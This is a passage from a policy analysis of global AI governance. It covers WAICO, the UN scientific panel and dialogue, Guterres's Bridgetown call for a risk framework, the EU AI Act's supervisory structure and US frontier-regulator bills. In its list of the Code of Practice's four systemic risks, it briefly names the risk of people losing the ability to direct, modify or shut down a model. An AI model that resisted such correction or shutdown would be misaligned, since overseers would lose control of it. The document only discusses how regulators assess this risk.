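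Magliveras worries that three ratifications are too few. If WAICO began with three members, two would make a quorum, and one could decide alone if the other abstained. Other signatories may ratify soon, but the agreement doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Whether WAICO is broad because it cannot compel

WAICO's weakness probably explains much of its breadth. A government that joins doesn't have to let anyone examine its police software or its companies' models, so it has little reason to argue over which uses of AI the organization covers. SESEC traces WAICO to China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, which emphasizes respect for national sovereignty. States as different as Iran, Brazil and Indonesia would have found it much harder to agree on common inspections.

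The members' interests may be just as important. Most members have limited AI technology of their own, as SESEC points out, and the organization's main priorities are building capacity and matching supply with demand. Countries that want help with AI want it in farming, medicine and schools, so an organization that offers this help will cover many subjects, whatever its powers. In this respect WAICO resembles the part of the IAEA that promotes nuclear technology, though WAICO has no inspectors.

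WAICO has no powers of compulsion, but its membership is still not universal. The United States and the EU countries have not joined, even though membership would not require them to open any laboratories to inspection. They may doubt that an organization based in Shanghai would treat their interests fairly, or they may prefer the forums they already have.

WAICO could also have more influence than its powers suggest. SESEC asks whether its open structure will lead to genuine pluralism or to the adoption of Chinese-led standards. If WAICO published a voluntary standard for AI scanners and many members used it, foreign manufacturers would have a commercial reason to follow it. Trade law might strengthen that reason if the WTO treated the standard as international. National regulators and other standards bodies would then have to deal with a rival standard.

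WAICO is good evidence that dozens of states will sign up to one organization for nearly all civilian AI. But nobody asked those states to accept a broad regulator, so it is weak evidence that they would.

### The UN advisers and the question of an agency

The UN considered a central institution before China made its proposal. In October 2023, Secretary-General Guterres appointed a High-level Advisory Body of experts serving in their personal capacity. The UN AI Advisory Body's *Interim Report* (2023) left the choice open, referring to "an institution or a network of institutions" anchored in the UN.

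The UN AI Advisory Body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), favored a network. The body found that many parts of the UN deal with AI but that none does so comprehensively. It also found that seven countries took part in all seven of the prominent AI initiatives it examined outside the UN, while 118 took part in none. It proposed a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards and a network to help countries build capacity. A small AI office in the UN Secretariat would connect these efforts. The body specified that the dialogue would not mean "global governance of all aspects of AI".

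They did not recommend an agency with powers of inspection, monitoring, verification and enforcement, but thought states might have to consider one if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated.

Both conditions make sense, because states are more likely to accept inspections if they fear something worse, and inspectors need a manageable number of places to inspect. But the experts did not say how serious or how concentrated the risks would have to be, so governments can accept the conditions and still dispute for years whether they have been met.

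Guterres said in November 2026 that the capacity to turn AI into weapons was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies, according to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026). But open-weight models follow the leading ones within months, so even if only a few developers built the leading models, an agency would have little control over abilities that had already spread.

### What the UN panel and dialogue may do

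The General Assembly adopted two of the experts' ideas in August 2025, when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members assess existing research and write an annual report that should inform policy without prescribing it. They have no right to enter a company or demand its test results. Governments, companies and other groups discuss AI at the dialogue, which cannot adopt binding rules.

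Neither body deals with military AI. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft from June, limits the resolution to the "non-military domain". WAICO, the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention have comparable exclusions. The institutions that seem to cover all of AI therefore leave out the uses that governments guard most closely. This weakens the idea that a broad agency would cover both the hospital and the army that use the same faulty model. Unless its founders broke with this pattern, the agency would have no authority over the army.

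The dialogue has succeeded in including many countries. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the dialogue's first session, in Geneva in July, drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined a discussion of AI before. A forum with no powers can admit everyone at little risk, and its wide membership helps show what different countries need.

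The panel shows another advantage of breadth. In a November 2026 brief on building AI capacity, it emphasized the value of countries testing systems in their own languages. allAfrica reports that models still perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. This weakness could affect clinics, schools and courts at once, so it doesn't belong naturally to WHO, UNESCO or any other sectoral body, but a scientific panel can study it without deciding which of them is in charge.

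The panel cannot make anyone repair the weakness. It can recommend tests, but a developer may decide that a language has too few paying users to justify the cost. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped negotiate the creation of both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that their mandates would come up for review only in 2027 or 2028. Any member state can propose a General Assembly resolution before then, but it would not bind developers. Oweke also thinks it would be very hard to persuade the United States to give the UN a larger role.

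Friederike Schüür of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, told Stokel-Walker that countries should handle what they can themselves and that the UN should concentrate on the more modest task of dealing with problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them.

The UN AI Advisory Body proposed that states voluntarily share reports of significant incidents that strained or exceeded the capacity of their own agencies. A hospital's discovery that a model misreads grainy images might not meet that threshold, so an incident service would need broader reporting rules to include it. The service could cover every civilian use of AI with a small staff, because it would collect and pass on reports without deciding whether a product was lawful.

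### What Guterres asked for at Bridgetown

On November 23, 2026, the UN and Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown. At its close, Guterres asked member states to begin discussing a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He wanted it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards, basic transparency, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, along with help for countries to put these into practice. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urged states to develop the framework within a year.

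Guterres had supported the idea of an "IAEA for AI" in 2023, but at Bridgetown he listed tasks without naming an organization to carry them out. Independent evaluation of advanced models is the central task in many plans for a narrow agency, but national institutes could also do it and accept each other's results. So governments can begin talks without first agreeing on an agency. They would still have to decide whose evaluation counts if an American institute approved a model and a Chinese one called it dangerous.

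The request is not binding, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. The framework is not limited to catastrophic risk, since common testing and transparency could apply to a hiring program as well as a frontier model. States that want a narrow pact and states that want broad rules can both support it for now, and their disagreement would emerge only when they drafted the text.

The summit also combined safety with development. Participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. They also proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give countries a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips. In their call to action, they asked for more investment in AI in the Global South. Theorists expect this kind of linkage when some governments care more about danger and others about access. It may help bring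 countries into the framework, but it would also broaden the work beyond model testing.

Two leaders suggested ways to control developers without an agency. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and wanted it to be a condition of the sale. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could enter markets. A developer could refuse the terms of a customer as small as Barbados, but would find it harder to refuse a large group of countries that demanded the same clause. A kill switch could protect a bank from a faulty AI agent, but it could not protect Barbados from a virus that someone had designed with a model abroad.

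### One European law with many supervisors

The EU's AI Act covers more uses than any international AI agency would probably regulate. It bans a few practices and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, including many in hiring, credit, education, policing and medical devices. It also places duties on companies that make general-purpose models. It does not cover systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes.

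Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale meet legal requirements, supervise most AI systems. The act often relies on regulators that already know a sector. For example, a bank's financial supervisor normally checks the AI that the bank uses to decide on loans.

Suppose the medical company, the bank and the arms manufacturer from the earlier example all build on one model in the EU. The AI Office supervises the model. A notified body (a testing organization approved by a national government) examines the chest-scan tool before sale if medical-device law requires it, and the medical authorities monitor the tool afterwards. A market surveillance authority supervises the bank's hiring program, because recruiting staff is not a financial service. If the targeting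 system is purely military, nobody supervises it under the act.

EU law therefore divides oversight the way defenders of a narrow agency propose, with one office responsible for the model and other authorities for its uses.

### When the model and the product have different supervisors

The arrangement becomes difficult when the scanner misses tumors in grainy images. The fault may lie in the original model, the medical company's further training, or the software that prepares each image. The medical authority can examine the finished tool, but the model's developer may hold the information needed to find the cause, and each company has a reason to blame the other.

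Article 75 of the act lets a national authority ask the AI Office for help if it has made appropriate efforts to get necessary information about a model and failed. The office must supply the information it considers relevant within 30 days. That is a long wait for patients who need scans, but medical-device law lets the authorities restrict the tool while they investigate.

The act also normally requires developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models information about the models' abilities and limitations. Those companies can complain to the AI Office if they think a developer has broken its duties. The medical company therefore has a legal route to the model's supervisor that it doesn't have at the international level.

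Such links help only if people use them. A hospital might report a poor result to the medical company without suspecting the model, and the company might correct its own software and tell nobody else. The AI Office could then miss a fault that also affected another company's product. An international version would need at least the EU's duties to share information, and would probably need to require the reporting of shared faults more explicitly.

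In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, as part of its Digital Omnibus package, that would give the AI Office a larger supervisory role. The office alone would supervise many AI systems built on a general-purpose model if the same company had developed both. It would also supervise AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A company that sells a chatbot based on its own model would then have one main supervisor for both. The proposal excluded medical devices and other regulated products, so the chest-scan tool and its underlying model would still have separate supervisors, even if one company had made both.

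The Commission also proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, to December 2027 at the latest for those such as hiring and to August 2028 for regulated products. Technical standards were late, and many countries had been slow to appoint authorities. The duties for new general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025. Supervising a few developers through one office seems to have been easier to start than preparing authorities in 27 countries for thousands of products. The comparison is imperfect because the model rules had an earlier deadline from the start.

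### The four risks in the Code of Practice

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and completed in July 2025, turns the AI Act's broad definition of systemic risk into specific work for developers. Those that follow its safety and security chapter must always assess four risks:

- The model could help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.
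- People could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model.
- The model could enable large or sophisticated cyberattacks.
- The model could enable harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

This is good evidence that a regulator with a broad definition still needs a short list of risks. The first three risks also appear in most plans for a catastrophic-risk agency and in California's law. Officials and developers with very different views on privacy or employment can at least agree to test for them.

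Manipulation would be harder for a global agency to handle. Testers can measure whether a model changes people's opinions, but they also have to decide when persuasion becomes harmful. Governments that disagree about political speech would also disagree about this, and some might label criticism as manipulation in order to suppress it. The EU has common laws and courts to restrain such abuse, although its members disagree about speech too.

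Developers must also look for systemic risks beyond these four, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. If an international statute copied this approach, the agency's daily work would be narrower than its legal mandate, and a later director could widen that work without amending the statute.

The code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding. Developers can show that they comply with those duties by following the code or by other adequate means. Meta declined to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, but both companies still had to obey the act. A global agency could copy the code's text quite easily, but without a binding law behind it, a developer that refused to sign might have no obligations to the agency.

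### One frontier regulator in the United States

Some American lawmakers want a single national regulator for frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three proposals that would place such a regulator in the Department of Commerce. All three would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. None had become law by December 4, 2026.

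The proposals differ in how much control they give the regulator. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

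These bills support the view that one regulator could oversee frontier AI. Their sponsors want it to have strong powers over a small group of companies, and they don't need to settle every question about AI in schools or hospitals first. But the bills show only what their sponsors want, and Congress may reject or weaken all three. Even if Congress created such a regulator, it would have no authority to inspect a laboratory in China.

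### Why European and American regulators prove little about a global one

The EU can enforce a broad AI law because its members had already given its institutions unusual powers. EU law applies directly to companies, and the Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the Commission and a national government disagree about their powers, the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the dispute. No court would have the same authority over both WHO and an AI agency.

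The EU also has a market that large developers want to enter. An American company that dislikes European tests may still accept them to keep its European customers. A global agency would have no market of its own and would depend on members to close theirs. The EU has less influence over a foreign developer that keeps a dangerous model for its own use and never supplies it in Europe.

The EU's AI Office has had enforcement powers for only a few months, so it is too early to judge how well it works. Over several years, it may provide useful evidence on how to test models, share findings with sectoral authorities and keep a list of risks up to date. It will provide less evidence on whether rival governments would trust the same inspectors, because EU members had agreed to common institutions long before they regulated AI.

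Under Trager and colleagues' plan, an American regulator would at least give an international agency something to certify. China would need a regulator too, and each government would have to accept that the other's was honest.

No existing international AI body has both a narrow mandate for frontier models and the power to inspect them. This may be because states will never accept such a body, or because they have not yet seriously tried to create one. WAICO and the UN bodies cannot show which explanation is right, because their founders designed them for cooperation and discussion. Negotiations on the framework that Guterres requested could give better evidence, especially if the United States and China had to decide whether foreign evaluators may test their companies' unreleased models.
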